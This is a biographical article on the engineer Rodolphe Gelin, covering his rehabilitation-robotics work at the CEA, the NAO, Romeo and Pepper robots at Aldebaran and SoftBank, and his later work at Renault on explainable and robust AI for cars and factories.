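# Rodolphe Gelin: a career in robotics and AI at the CEA, Aldebaran, SoftBank Robotics and Renault

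## Engineering training and robotics research at the CEA

Rodolphe Gelin, born in 1965, is a French engineer who has spent his career working on robots and artificial intelligence. He began at the CEA, the French public research body for atomic energy, which also runs robotics laboratories. He later directed research at Aldebaran, the Paris company that made the robots NAO, Romeo and Pepper, and then joined the carmaker Renault as an AI expert. He has written popular books on robots and AI.

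| Date | Qualification or post |
|---|---|
| 1988 | Diploma from the École des Ponts et Chaussées |
| About 1988 to 2008 | CEA: robotics engineer, then manager of research teams |
| December 2008 or 2009 | Aldebaran: head of collaborative projects |
| End of 2015 or 2016 | Chief scientific officer of the same company |
| 2019 | Renault: AI expert |

Most of these dates come from short biographical notes, which differ slightly. Goldsmiths, University of London, dates his arrival at Aldebaran to December 2008. *The Interplay of Aldebaran and RoboCup* (Ferrein and Steinbauer, 2016) gives 2009, using the company's later name, SoftBank Robotics, and dates his promotion to chief scientist to 2016. The Disruptory's *An Interview with Aldebaran Chief Scientific Officer Rodolphe Gelin* (2016) dates the promotion to the end of 2015. The 2019 move to Renault comes from *Rodolphe Gelin*, a profile by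 the Indian university UPES. The 1988 starting date at the CEA, the same year as his diploma, is an inference from The Disruptory's statement that he spent twenty years there, counting back from the end of 2008.

A few terms come up throughout Gelin's career. Rehabilitation robotics covers robots that help disabled people do everyday tasks or recover movement. A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, such as a head, a trunk and two arms. A companion robot is meant to live with a person and provide company and small services. In a collaborative project, companies and public laboratories do research together, usually with public money. Gelin later led the development of Romeo, a human-sized robot for older people that came out of such a project. The project had 12 partners and a budget of €10 million, according to The Disruptory.

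### A civil engineer at the atomic energy commission

Gelin's first diploma, from the École des Ponts et Chaussées, the French state's school of civil engineering, had no obvious connection with robots. His later postgraduate degree from the University of Paris VI did, as it was in artificial intelligence. Goldsmiths mentions this degree without a date.

Nobody can pick up nuclear fuel rods by hand, so the CEA, an atomic energy agency, relied on telemanipulators, mechanical arms that an operator works from a distance. In the 1970s its engineers adapted one of these arms into a system called Spartacus, which let people with little movement of their own move objects using a joystick. According to Fattal (2023), in *Technologies avancées d’Assistance ou de Suppléance de la déficience motrice*, the arm was a MAT 2 telemanipulator and the experiments took place at the Raymond Poincaré hospital,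 near Paris. By the time Gelin arrived, the CEA had been working on robots for disabled people for a decade or more.

According to Ferrein and Steinbauer, Gelin spent ten years at the CEA working on the control of mobile robots for industry and on rehabilitation robotics. Controlling a mobile robot means repeatedly working out where it is, where it should go next and how fast each wheel must turn to get it there without hitting anything. Ferrein and Steinbauer do not name the machines he worked on or the companies that wanted them. *Rodolphe Gelin*, a profile in the French AI magazine ActuIA, describes the same two fields in nearly the same words, as does UPES. All three probably drew on one text, possibly Gelin's own, so their agreement does little to confirm the account.

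The CSAuthors page *Rodolphe Gelin*, from a database of computer science authors, lists at least 14 papers between 2001 and 2023. Only *The first moves of the AFMASTER workstation* (Gelin, Lesigne and colleagues, 2001), published in the journal *Advanced Robotics*, dates from his CEA years. The next is from 2009, when he was already at Aldebaran. The database may well have missed papers, and engineers on industrial contracts often write internal reports that are not public. The 2001 paper still makes rehabilitation robotics the part of his CEA work that outsiders can examine in any detail.

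### From MASTER to AFMASTER

AFMASTER was a late descendant of MASTER, a French acronym for an autonomous manipulator serving people with tetraplegia. In *Dimensions technique et psychologique d’une assistance robotisée*, Delahoche, Rémy-Néris and colleagues (2004) date the MASTER programme to 1985, three years before Gelin's diploma, and say the CEA led it.

Tetraplegia is paralysis that affects the arms as well as the legs, typically after damage to the spinal cord in the neck. How much a person can still do depends on the height of the injury. According to Fattal, damage at the fourth cervical level leaves no useful muscle in the arms. At the fifth, the shoulder works and the elbow bends, but the hand cannot grip anything. At the sixth, bending the wrist can produce a weak passive grip. In a 1976 survey of 74 people with tetraplegia that Fattal cites, 75% put arm and hand movement first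 among the abilities they wanted back. A robot arm can do some of the fetching and placing that the hand used to do, though it does not restore the hand itself.

The CEA's robotics unit, at Fontenay-aux-Roses outside Paris, built a first MASTER prototype and tested it for a year in French rehabilitation centres, where staff and users criticised it freely. *Clinical evaluation of the 'MASTER' robot system* (Cammoun, Détriché and colleagues, 1993) reported these trials and described a redesigned version, due for evaluation in French and European projects in 1992–93. The European work was called RAID, for "Robot to Assist the Integration of Disabled". *The Useworthiness of Robots for People with Physical Disabilities* (Eftring, 1999) lists Eftring's partners on RAID, including Riadh Cammoun and Françoise Lauture of the CEA, who co-wrote the 1993 paper, the English arm maker Oxford Intelligent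 Machines, and a Swedish team at Lund University.

Gelin's name first appears in 2001, as first author of the AFMASTER paper. He is not an author of the 1993 paper or of a longer description and evaluation of MASTER from 1999, which Delahoche and colleagues cite. His co-authors in 2001 were Jean-Pierre Michel, Bernard Lesigne and Michel Busnel. Lesigne and Busnel had been there much longer. Lesigne was already presenting MASTER at a conference in 1987, and Busnel was first author of the 1999 evaluation. Gelin should therefore not be credited with the idea of the robotic workstation. He joined a programme that already had a working concept and years of trials behind it, and took a leading part in its next machine.

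The new name, AFMASTER, probably refers to Afma Robotics, the French company that took over the effort to sell MASTER after Oxford Intelligent Machines stopped making arms. If so, AFMASTER was an attempt to turn a research machine into a product.

### How the workstation carries out a task

The best descriptions of these stations are of RAID and MASTER in the 1990s. AFMASTER may have differed in its arm and other details, but it is the same type of station, with an arm fixed in place and surrounded by objects whose positions the engineers set in advance.

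Fattal describes an arm with six degrees of freedom, the minimum for putting a gripper at any point within reach and at any angle. The gripper carries sensors, and the furniture around the arm is built for it, with numbered compartments. The engineers program each movement when they install the robot, including how to reach a given compartment, how to approach the object in it and where to take it. The user then starts a whole task by picking a pictogram or, in Eftring's description of RAID, by pressing a button or choosing from a menu on the computer screen. The arm runs through the stored sequence without the user steering it.

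Lesigne gave the example of a person who wants to reread a letter on paper. The person writes the letter on the computer, prints it and selects the task of fetching the page. The arm then goes to the printer, picks up the sheet and lays it on a reading board in front of him. In a 2003 remark that Fattal quotes, Lesigne spoke as both a user of the station and one of its engineers. He valued being able to complete a whole job without calling anyone over.

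The command device has to suit the user. Someone who cannot move a hand may still be able to use their voice, breath or tongue, and Delahoche and colleagues describe MASTER as having a single interface, adapted to the operator's disability. Because the user only chooses tasks, very limited input is enough. With one reliable switch, a user could in principle step through a menu and confirm a choice, but could not comfortably steer an arm through a room.

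Eftring argues that the approach suited office work because a robot that takes over the handling in an office leaves the person the meaningful part of the job (reading, writing, deciding), whereas in a factory little of the worker's job would remain. The Lund team built grippers for RAID that could take a book from a shelf, turn its pages, put a diskette into a computer, collect printed sheets and deliver a drink.

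Page-turning shows how hard the "easy" tasks were. The gripper has to separate one sheet from the next and turn only that sheet, forwards or backwards, with a movement suited to the book's size and paper quality. Stored movements adapt badly to books and paper because both bend. Eftring lists low reliability on complicated tasks and an inability to grasp slightly misplaced objects as common drawbacks of preprogrammed robots. The robot can't grasp a misplaced object because its arm goes to where the object should be.

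Fattal's criticism is harsher. He calls the stations very expensive, complex, bulky and rigid. He says they need a precise map of the workspace and take too long to set up and to learn. The last point is a little surprising, given how little the user has to do. He may mean the whole process of fitting a station to one person, which Eftring also found laborious because a single detail that did not work could make a robot unusable.

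### The arm on the wheelchair

Other engineers took the opposite approach with Manus, a Dutch arm from the mid-1980s that bolts onto an electric wheelchair and goes wherever its user goes. According to Fattal, it weighs 20 kg, reaches 80 cm and lifts 1.5 to 2 kg. Its user can pick something up from the floor, open the refrigerator or pour a glass of water in rooms that have not been adapted for the arm.

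This freedom means that the user has to steer the gripper. Placing it properly takes six numbers, three for its position and three for its angle, but an ordinary joystick supplies only two at a time. The user therefore has to switch between modes, moving the gripper in one and tilting it in another, or use a 16-key keypad. Eftring found that this took concentration and time, and that grasping and inserting objects were particularly difficult because they require control of position and angle together. Fattal, drawing on an assessment by Busnel and others, notes that Manus also widened the wheelchair by about 20 cm and could unbalance it on a sideways slope, and that users worried about a gripper holding a fork close to the face.

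| | Fixed workstation (RAID, MASTER) | Wheelchair arm (Manus) |
|---|---|---|
| What the user does | Chooses a task | Steers every movement |
| Where it works | One prepared desk | Wherever the wheelchair can go |
| Typical jobs | Books, paper, diskettes, a drink | Doors, shelves, objects on the floor |
| Main weakness | Fails if an object is out of place | Slow and tiring to control |

The workstation is the worse choice for most daily activities, because most of them happen away from a desk, though it looks like the better one for someone with a desk job and almost no arm movement. Gelin was still dealing with the same difficulty in 2016, when he told Ferrein and Steinbauer that an ordinary home is "quite hostile for our poor robot" because chairs come in many shapes, the light changes, and objects may have moved.

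### Trials without a market

APPROCHE, a French association that promotes robots for disabled people, tested a later version of the workstation and a later Manus with about a hundred disabled people in 1996 and 1997. Delahoche and colleagues, who report the trial, also report that by 2004 fewer than ten robots had been sold or supplied to disabled people in France. The ten largest French rehabilitation centres for people with tetraplegia had made fixed and wheelchair-mounted arms available, but hardly anyone had then applied for funding to get one.

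Price must explain part of this. In 1999, Eftring put the cost of a robot at $30,000 to $60,000. He cited a 1997 estimate of only about 150 users of assistive robots of all kinds worldwide, though perhaps 5,000 people in Sweden alone might benefit. Public bodies would not pay without evidence that the robots were worth having, and there was no such evidence without buyers. Delahoche and colleagues blame the commercial failure of DeVAR, a comparable workstation from Stanford University, on the cost of its industrial arm. By their account, the British Handy, which mainly helped people eat, sold more than any other assistive robot in the world. It too ran preprogrammed tasks, which suggests that the method was workable and that the problem was using a costly general-purpose arm for so many different desk tasks.

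Delahoche and colleagues thought money was only part of the explanation, though. They suspected psychological causes, and also pointed to the difficulty of learning to handle the machines and the bulk of an arm on a wheelchair. They proposed putting a Manus on a separate mobile base that would follow the wheelchair and come forward when needed. AFMASTER followed the general pattern, and Afma Robotics eventually stopped producing it.

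### Managing teams

After ten years as an engineer, Gelin led teams working on robotics, virtual reality and "cognitics" (from the French *cognitique*), an engineering field that applies knowledge of human perception and thought to the design of machines and software. ActuIA instead uses the term *sciences cognitives* (cognitive science). One of his early popular books was about virtual reality.

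Gelin probably did technical work at the CEA for a decade before moving into management around 1998, as Ferrein and Steinbauer report. He may therefore already have been a manager when the AFMASTER paper appeared in 2001. According to The Disruptory, he headed the whole programme in these three fields for all of his twenty years at the CEA, but this is very unlikely because he had just left engineering school when he started.

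Only biographical notes document this second decade, and they omit the size of his teams and their results. The Disruptory credits him with long experience in the day-to-day running of European and other collaborative projects. RAID had been one such project, in which a public laboratory, a small company that made robot arms, universities and hospitals worked on a single machine. Aldebaran, then about three years old, hired him to organise more projects of this kind.

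## Aldebaran and SoftBank Robotics: NAO, Romeo and Pepper

When Gelin arrived, Aldebaran had one robot, NAO, and plans for a much larger one. As head of collaborative projects, he ran research that the company carried out with outside laboratories and firms. According to The Disruptory, he led Romeo, the French projects GVLEX and YOJI, and two experiments in the European robotics programme ECHORD. He also supervised doctoral students doing their research at the company. He later became director of research, and around the start of 2016 he joined the board as chief scientific officer, responsible for innovation.

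| | NAO | Romeo | Pepper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | About 58 cm | 1.4 m | 1.2 m |
| Moves on | Legs | Legs | Wheels |
| First appearance | Prototype by 2006 | Public unveiling in 2014 | 2014 |
| Main users | Universities and schools | A few research laboratories | Shops, banks, stations, researchers |
| Gelin's part | Joined after its creation | Led the project | Co-wrote a 2018 paper about it |

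### NAO and the football teams

Aldebaran already had a prototype of NAO in 2006, more than two years before Gelin joined, so he had no part in its basic design. He nonetheless said "we" when he described those early years to Ferrein and Steinbauer in 2016.

Their interview was mostly about RoboCup, an international competition for robot football teams. In one of its leagues, every team plays with the same model of robot, so the teams compete only on software. In 2006 the organisers chose NAO to replace the four-legged robot the league had been using, although by Gelin's account NAO was still "just a fragile prototype". Aldebaran then had to rush to supply seven teams, its first customers, and its engineers spent a lot of time helping them program and fix the robots.

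Gelin named two features of NAO that came directly from football. Aldebaran added a lower camera because the robots needed to detect a ball close to their feet. The teams also invented a quick way for NAO to get up after a fall, which Aldebaran long used as the official routine. At least one former competitor later joined Aldebaran to work on its walking software.

But football was too small a market to pay for the robot. Gelin called it a niche and compared it to Formula 1 for a carmaker. The teams mattered commercially because they resembled NAO's eventual buyers, who were mostly researchers and teachers. One of NAO's best-known uses was in the education of autistic children. Gelin told The Disruptory that Aldebaran had never imagined this use, and that specialists in the field had the idea and tested it successfully.

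Gelin thought a home would be much harder for a robot than a pitch. Programmers know the shape of the pitch and the size of the ball in advance, the lighting is good, and the only obstacles are other robots. A home has none of this regularity, and he thought the hardest thing there for the robot to understand was probably the human being. Because the robot looks roughly human, people speak and gesture to it as they would to a person, and they refer to a great deal of common knowledge that its software lacks.

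### Building Romeo

Gelin led the Romeo project, which aimed to build a robot that could help elderly and disabled people at home. The robot had to be taller than NAO, which could not reach a door handle or take a glass from a table. It was also meant to walk around the home, unlike AFMASTER, which had worked from a fixed desk.

The first phase ran from January 2009 to September 2012. It began so soon after Gelin's arrival that others must have done much of the work of finding partners and money, and Aldebaran may well have hired him to run it. In *ROMEO*, his slides for a workshop in Osaka, Gelin (2012) put the public share of the €10 million budget at €4.9 million, from the French government, the Paris region and the city. He counted 13 partners (four small companies, eight laboratories and an institute), one more than The Disruptory does. They included specialists in speech, vision and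 robot planning.

The partners worked from a scenario about "Mr Smith", an elderly man with poor sight who lives alone. Romeo was to follow his speech and gestures, help with daily tasks, play with his grandchildren and raise the alarm if he fainted. IEN Europe's *Romeo* quotes Gelin as saying the robot would also be able to climb stairs, support people who have difficulty walking and fetch objects from another room.

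Romeo weighed about 40 kg and had 41 degrees of freedom, or independent movements, including four for its eyes. Electric jacks moved the three vertebrae in its spine. Cables and screws moved the legs, and a stiff composite shell around each leg carried the load. The hand had three fingers and a thumb but only one motor, so it could close around an object but not move each finger separately. AZoRobotics (2010) also mentions "backdrivable" actuators, which let a person move a joint by pushing against it. This makes a robot of this weight less dangerous to stand next to.

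To move a joint, the control system compares the joint's measured position with its target position and calculates a speed. It then compares that speed with the joint's actual speed and calculates how much current to send to the motor. Repeating this many times a second lets the joint follow a planned path even when the load changes. Walking is far harder than moving an arm bolted to a desk, because the robot must coordinate dozens of joints while balancing on two feet.

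The engineers first made the torso as one large rigid piece that held the neck, arms, spine and batteries. According to Gelin's slides, it was hard to assemble and the arms were badly placed. The engineers replaced it with a lattice that left more room inside, and redesigned the head to make it sturdier and easier to put together.

Romeo took longer than planned. In December 2010, AZoRobotics expected it in March 2011. In November 2012, two months after the first phase had formally ended, Gelin could show moving legs and simulations. He told the Osaka workshop that Romeo would walk "for real" in December. He planned to deliver one robot to a university in Vienna in February 2013 and four to French laboratories that June.

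Aldebaran unveiled Romeo at the Innorobo trade fair in 2014. In *All about Romeo*, a post on a robot reseller's blog, Mazzari reports that four European laboratories had bought one by then. She describes a robot that could walk, recognise faces and grasp objects, but she calls it a research prototype and lists opening a door or picking things up from a table among its long-term goals. After five years and €10 million, the project had therefore produced a robot for laboratories to work on, which was still far from being Mr Smith's assistant.

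### Romeo's second phase

Gelin then obtained the money for a four-year second phase, Romeo 2, which began in 2013 with support from Bpifrance, the French public investment bank. According to The Disruptory, it had 14 partners and €20 million. In 2012 Gelin had expected 18 partners and €27 million, and Goldsmiths also lists 18 partners. Romeo now served mainly as a test bed. According to *Romeo 2*, a web page about the project, Aldebaran used it to try out technologies that might go into later products.

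Much of the new work was on perception. In *Romeo2 Project* (2014), Pandey, Gelin and colleagues described a system with five layers. The first collects raw signals from cameras, microphones and touch sensors. The second uses them to learn, for example, a face or the shape of a chair. The third recognises what has been learned when it appears again, the fourth tracks it as it moves, and the fifth estimates what the person is doing or intends to do. The result determines what the robot should look or listen for next. Other projects had simplified the problem by sticking markers on objects or ignoring sound, but the Romeo 2 partners wanted a single system that did not depend on one prepared task.

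The programmers gave Romeo 26 topics of conversation, each with an activation level that rose or fell with what the user said and what the sensors detected. In one demonstration, the user wanted to read a book but had ignored a reminder to take his medicine. The system had recorded that he had not taken it, so the medicine topic became more active than the book topic, and Romeo urged him to take it.

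In another demonstration, an object was behind a box, and the system estimated that a seated person would have to stand up and lean forward to see and reach it. The system had also identified a table as a place to put objects. From these two results, the robot could choose a spot on the table where the person would see the object and reach it with the least effort. This way of fetching is much more flexible than the stored movements of the old workstations.

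The results were preliminary. Combining cameras with microphones separated two people's voices better than microphones alone. Fourteen people who did memory and thinking exercises with a robot gave it average scores above 6 out of 7 for empathy, niceness and politeness. Those scores are weak evidence that the robot would be useful at home, because politeness is one of the easier things to program and Pandey and colleagues had no comparison group without a robot.

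### SoftBank and Pepper

The Japanese group SoftBank bought Aldebaran in 2012 for $100 million, according to Demaitre (2025) in *Aldebaran, maker of Pepper and Nao robots, put in receivership*. The purchase led to Pepper, which appeared in 2014. Amit Kumar Pandey and Gelin recounted its history in *A Mass-Produced Sociable Humanoid Robot*, a 2018 article in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Magazine*. SoftBank first needed Pepper for business use, in places such as its own shops, and later adapted it for homes.

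Pepper has a head, two arms and a tablet on its chest. Instead of legs, it has three wheels that let it move in any direction. Because it has wheels, it doesn't have to use energy to balance, and Gelin told Ferrein and Steinbauer that it could run for 12 hours and that people could use it safely at home all day. But the wheels also keep Pepper from climbing stairs, which Gelin had promised Romeo would be able to do.

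Pepper's head holds cameras, a depth sensor and microphones. Lasers and sonar in the base detect obstacles, and touch sensors respond to a hand on the head. The software uses these sensors to find people nearby, turn towards them, and gesture while holding simple conversations. SoftBank and Aldebaran advertised Pepper as the first robot that "reads emotions", a phrase Keay (2015) quotes in *Bruno Maisonnier moves on from Aldebaran*.

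Gelin was a senior figure in the company's research while it developed Pepper, and some of the Romeo 2 work on conversation eventually ran on Pepper. His biographies credit him with leading the development of Romeo, but not of Pepper.

The first French trial in a shop began in October 2015, with seven Peppers in a Carrefour supermarket in Claye-Souilly, outside Paris. They suggested recipes and wines and asked customers whether they were satisfied. A company spokeswoman quoted by AFP in *Friendly robot Pepper makes European debut in France* (2015) said the main point was to entertain people and see how they reacted. Peppers also went into French railway stations. Gelin concluded from encounters like these that people worried at first about their jobs or physical contact, relaxed when they saw what the robot could do, and finally asked for it to be more intelligent.

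A novelty like Pepper has to stay useful after customers have seen it a few times. In the United States, Pepper cost $30,000, or $2,000 plus $550 a month, and Demaitre reports that only 15% of companies planned to renew their three-year contracts. He also found Pepper and NAO too limited and not robust enough for commercial work.

The company's founder, Bruno Maisonnier, left in early 2015. SoftBank already held 95% of the shares, and he agreed to sell it the rest. Keay reports that Fumihide Tomizawa, the president of SoftBank's robotics company, took over as chief executive on 4 March. In 2016 SoftBank renamed the business SoftBank Robotics.

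Gelin's work changed less than the company did. Romeo 2 started after the purchase and continued after Maisonnier left, and Gelin was promoted within about a year of Maisonnier's departure. In July 2016, when Pepper was used mainly in shops, he still expected the big market to be help for elderly people and companions for the home. He also hoped that Pepper would become a standard robot for RoboCup@Home, a contest in household tasks, as NAO had for football. In 2017 the organisers opened a league in which every team used a Pepper.

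### Trials with older people

In May 2016 Gelin told The Disruptory that the company was about to have a robot spend several days each with some elderly people. The robot would learn about the person, who would have time to discover what it could and could not do. The plan suited Romeo 2. According to the robot catalogue Leobotics, its purpose was to judge over time whether an assistant robot was worth having at home.

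Fifteen older people later lived with a Pepper day and night for a week, in what may be the trial he meant. Average satisfaction fell from 6.8 on the first day to 6.0 on the eighth, a small drop considering how often the robot malfunctioned. The participants saw it as an assistant and a link with family and friends, never as an intruder. The researchers thought it could become useful for giving reminders and alerting relatives, but only if it got better at following a person around. They still wanted it tested in more familiar surroundings, so the trial did not yet prove that it could cope with an ordinary home.

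Romeo 2's speech researchers tested conversation more closely at the Broca hospital in Paris, using NAO and Pepper rather than Romeo itself. *Towards metrics of Evaluation of Pepper robot as a Social Companion* (Garcia, Béchade and colleagues, 2017) reports three sessions with a total of 32 older people. A person secretly entered the emotions that NAO was supposed to detect in one session, and Pepper ran on its own in the other two. The robot told jokes, played a music quiz and tried to persuade people to drink a glass of water, changing its approach if they sounded annoyed.

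The software classified the sound of a voice as joyful, sad, angry or neutral. It was right half the time at best and one time in eight at worst, which is worse than guessing at random. Garcia and colleagues had trained it on speakers aged 20 to 50, whereas the participants were between 70 and 85 and spoke more slowly. Many of the sound clips were also too short. The figures apply to a research module from their own laboratory, not to Pepper's commercial software, but they show how poorly a robot said to read emotions could read those of the people Romeo was designed for.

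It was better at telling positive reactions from negative ones over a whole turn of speech. Most participants enjoyed themselves, but errors in ordinary speech recognition could still spoil the conversation. When one participant hesitantly but correctly named the singer Charles Trenet, Pepper told them they were wrong, and they no longer wanted to talk to it.

*Un robot dans les foyers*, by Deuff, Coronado and colleagues, describes a separate study in which the telecoms company Orange and several universities placed Pepper with ten households of recent retirees for two days each. Some people grew fond of the robot, but they were frustrated when conversation failed, because its shape had led them to expect it to talk properly. Gelin had described much the same problem in 2016.

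The best evidence of a benefit comes from CARESSES, a European project that put Peppers with specially written software into care homes. BBC Science Focus' *'Culturally competent' robot improves mental health in the elderly* reports an improvement in residents' mental health and a small reduction in loneliness after two weeks. This is encouraging for companionship, but it is not evidence that robots can help with fetching, lifting or walking, the tasks for which Romeo was built.

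### The company after Gelin

Gelin left for Renault in 2019, and SoftBank Robotics' decline became public soon afterwards. SoftBank stopped producing Pepper in 2020 or 2021. In 2022 it sold the European business to the German company United Robotics Group, which brought back the name Aldebaran. About half the staff lost their jobs around the time of the sale. Aldebaran said it had sold about 20,000 NAOs and 17,000 Peppers in total.

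The new owner added Plato, a serving robot for hotels and restaurants, but stopped funding Aldebaran in August 2024. In a written question, *Liquidation de l'entreprise Aldebaran*, the French member of parliament Clouet reports the employees' complaint that the German side had treated the company as a mere cost centre and taken over the sale of its robots. The complaint may have some merit, but Aldebaran was already losing money when it was sold. ActuIA puts its losses at €156 million between 2019 and 2022, mostly before the sale, and says that the expected orders for service robots had never come.

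Aldebaran entered court protection in January 2025 and receivership in February. Two possible buyers came forward, but neither deal went through, and on 2 June the court ordered its liquidation. (Demaitre's headline calls this receivership, but he quotes a company lawyer on "compulsory liquidation", and Robotics and Automation News (2025) also reports a liquidation.)

The Chinese technology company Maxvision bought Aldebaran's main assets in July 2025, including its patents and other intellectual property. Yicai Global's *China's Maxvision Plans Toy Robot Line After Buying Assets* gives the price as €900,000, roughly a hundredth of what SoftBank had paid for the whole company in 2012. On 28 August Maxvision set up a French subsidiary, Maxtronics, which now develops, sells and supports NAO.

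## Renault and work on trustworthy AI

In 2019 Gelin moved from SoftBank Robotics to Renault, where his main subject became neural networks. UPES describes him as Renault's expert in deep learning for autonomous and connected vehicles, in charge of the company's work on trustworthy AI. Deep learning means training large neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Trustworthy AI is AI that a company can show to be safe, reliable and explainable enough to use in a product such as a car.

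Gelin's title at Renault varied. *Artificial intelligence, here to help?*, an undated article on Renault Group's LinkedIn account, calls him "Expert Leader IA" (IA is French for AI). It discusses ChatGPT as a novelty, so it probably dates from 2023. Expert leader is a senior technical rank. According to Bastard, in *How expertise guides Renault Group's decisions in a rapidly changing world*, Renault has nearly 1,000 specialists in its expert community but only 50 expert leaders, who update the strategic plans for their fields of technology every year. A conference programme from the consultancy Artefact lists Gelin as "Expert AI and Robotics" on 17 September 2024. The public record of his post ends there, so it is unclear whether he still held it in 2026.

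### AI in Renault's cars and factories

In the LinkedIn article, Gelin said Renault had used AI for many years and called the latest wave "not a revolution but an evolution". His most visible example was the camera used by the driving aids. Renault Group's *Artificial intelligence in driving aids, for more intelligent cars* explains that a neural network interprets the camera's images, for example to find lane markings or read speed limits. Renault's sign reader learned from millions of photos of real signs. Rule-based software can then apply the highway code to what the network finds. The onboard AI cannot update itself, so it does not keep learning after the car is sold.

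Renault also uses AI in its factories. Anthony Vouillon, a data science manager, described a system that compares photos of a car's left and right tyres and raises an alarm if they do not match, a check an operator used to do by eye. By the time of the article, Renault had identified 150 new projects that might benefit from AI, and Gelin was working with its scientific director, Luc Julia, and a community of 400 developers, users and facilitators. He wanted everyone who needed AI to use it, "as long as they do it well", and preferred to learn what people on the ground needed before looking for a technical solution. The article is promotional and gives no error rates for these systems.

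### Why a good test score is not enough

Conventional car software starts from written requirements. For example, a requirement might say that the car must brake if an object is less than 20 metres ahead and the car is travelling faster than 30 km/h. An engineer can enter 19 metres and 31 km/h and check that the car brakes. But nobody can define a pedestrian this way in terms of pixels. *SAFE AI*, from the German software engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, states more generally that engineers often cannot completely describe the requirements on an AI system, although it has to work in an almost infinite range of situations.

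Suppose engineers train a pedestrian detector on 90,000 street photos and test it on another 10,000, and it is right 99% of the time. Most of the photos show upright people in daylight. One wet evening, a woman crosses the road behind a large umbrella that hides her head and shoulders. The network gives the camera image a score of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The car treats only scores above 0.5 as pedestrians, so it does not brake.

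The 99% was correct for scenes like the test photos, but this scene was different, so there is no faulty line of code to repair. The engineers can add photos of umbrellas, which will help with umbrellas but perhaps not with the next unusual sight. They can also add a second calculation that measures how far an image is from the training data. If the image is too far from that data, the car disregards the low score and slows down or alerts the driver.

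Rojat, Puget and colleagues, including Gelin, recommend a confidence threshold of this kind in their 2021 survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*. They doubt that training on more and more disturbances can ever guarantee safety, and give the example of a stop sign with a white sticker, which networks had misread in an earlier experiment.

### Explaining a network's output

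The survey mostly covers explainable AI, methods that show why a trained model gave a particular output. Renault and the ANRT, a French association that supports doctoral research in companies, funded Thomas Rojat, the first author. Gelin is fifth of six authors, so he was more likely a supervisor than the main writer. Another co-author, David Filliat, had worked with him on Romeo 2.

A time series is a quantity measured repeatedly over time, such as a car's speed or the vibration of a motor. Suppose a network receives ten seconds of vibration readings and outputs a fault probability of 0.90. There are two common ways to find out which readings mattered.

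The first is perturbation, in which an engineer blanks out part of the signal and runs the network again. If blanking seconds 4 and 5 lowers the probability to 0.30, while blanking seconds 8 and 9 lowers it only to 0.88, the earlier stretch mattered much more. In principle, this works on any model if the engineer can change its inputs and compare its outputs, even without seeing inside it.

Backpropagation does need access to the inside. The software runs the network once, then works backwards through its layers to calculate how much a tiny change in each reading would alter the output. One version multiplies this rate of change by the reading itself:

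contribution = x × ∂y/∂x

Here x is the reading and y is the output. A reading of 2 with a rate of change of 0.3 contributes 0.6. This method takes one forward pass and one backward pass, whereas perturbation needs a new run for every stretch the engineer blanks out.

The quality of such an explanation is hard to judge. Anyone can see whether software has highlighted the pedestrian or a lamp post in a street photo, but a highlighted stretch of a vibration signal may mean little even to a specialist. Rojat and colleagues found no generally accepted measure of quality. Of the 31 methods in their main comparison, 19 came without any evaluation of their explanations, and 27 were for developers, not for users or managers.

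Researchers can check an explanation numerically by altering the readings it marks as important and seeing whether the model's accuracy drops sharply. But altering separate points is a poor test of whether the network relies on a trend, so some researchers reverse the order of the points or replace them all with their average. Rojat and colleagues point out that even a correct explanation has limited value if a little noise would have changed the model's output.

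### Confiance.ai

Aircraft and defence companies had the same problem as Renault, and they worked on it together in Confiance.ai (*confiance* is French for trust). The research programme covered AI for critical products, those whose failure could seriously harm people or property. The launch announcement, *Programme « Confiance.ai »* (2021), gives 1 July 2021 as the official start, though work had begun in January. Renault was one of 13 founding partners, along with Airbus, Thales, the car parts maker Valeo and Gelin's first employer, the CEA. The research institute IRT SystemX ran the programme, which had a budget of €45 million over four years, including €30 million of public money.

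Like the work Aldebaran had hired Gelin to organise, this project was collaborative, and its budget was four and a half times that of Romeo's first phase. He was already presenting it in February 2021 with Juliette Mattioli of Thales. Their slides, *Methods and tools for trusted AI* (Mattioli and Gelin, 2021), listed four weaknesses of AI: biased training data, lack of robustness, data that go out of date, and "unknown unknowns", the dangers nobody has thought of. The plan was to start with learned systems in less critical uses and reach the most critical ones by 2024.

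### The wall of safety

Braunschweig, Gelin and Terrier (2022) reported on the first year of Confiance.ai in *The wall of safety for AI*. They used "wall" to mean a problem that could stop AI's progress and cause another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest like those of the 1970s and 1990s. They identified five walls: trust, energy, safety, interaction with humans, and "inhumanity", meaning machines' lack of common sense and causal reasoning. Confiance.ai concentrated on safety and left inhumanity to long-term research.

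The case for the inhumanity wall soon weakened. In slides on the Criteo AI Lab website (2025), Braunschweig accepted that large language models learn notions of common sense and seem to reason about causes, though "not like us". The predicted AI winter has not come either. The safety problem remains, because a more capable network still lacks a full specification to check it against.

Renault's test case was a factory system in which a neural network examined photos of chassis welds to help an operator find bad ones. Renault had chosen a neural network because people without software expertise could train it. It classified the welds very well, but the factory's quality managers did not trust it because these welds affect the safety of the car. The researchers had to collect evidence that would persuade them.

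Braunschweig and colleagues first tested robustness by adding blur, dead pixels or a change in brightness to a photo of a weld and recording how the errors grew as they increased the disturbance. The result is useful only if the disturbances resemble those in the factory, and they relied on the people responsible for the system to say which were realistic.

They also used explanation software to highlight the part of each photo that had most influenced the classification, and found that it was a particular part of the weld. This could reassure a manager that the network was not relying on the background, but it could not prove that the network had classified the weld correctly. The researchers had tried about a dozen explanation tools and found none that fully solved the problem.

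Other methods make the network itself harder to mislead:

- **A 1-Lipschitz network** has a mathematical limit on how fast its output can change. Suppose a positive score means a good weld and a negative score a bad one. If a photo scores +0.8, no change to the photo smaller than 0.8, on the chosen measure of distance between images, can make the score negative.
- **Randomised smoothing** classifies many copies of a photo, each with different random noise, and takes the most common answer.
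- **Adversarial training** adds photos with small, deliberately misleading changes to the training data, along with the correct answers.

None of these would necessarily have helped with the woman behind the umbrella, because they mostly protect against small changes to familiar images. For unfamiliar scenes, Braunschweig and colleagues wanted components that monitor whether they are within their "operational design domain", the conditions they were designed for. The system would give a warning near the edge of the domain and stop outside it. This requires engineers to define the domain precisely, which is easy for a minimum light level but hard for a condition such as "no unfamiliar objects".

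Renault and other carmakers also buy smart cameras from suppliers who do not share their source code or training data. Braunschweig and colleagues expected the programme to produce good questions to ask these suppliers, more than tools for answering them. This is a serious gap because Gelin's leading example of AI at Renault was a driving-aid camera.

### From the network to the whole car
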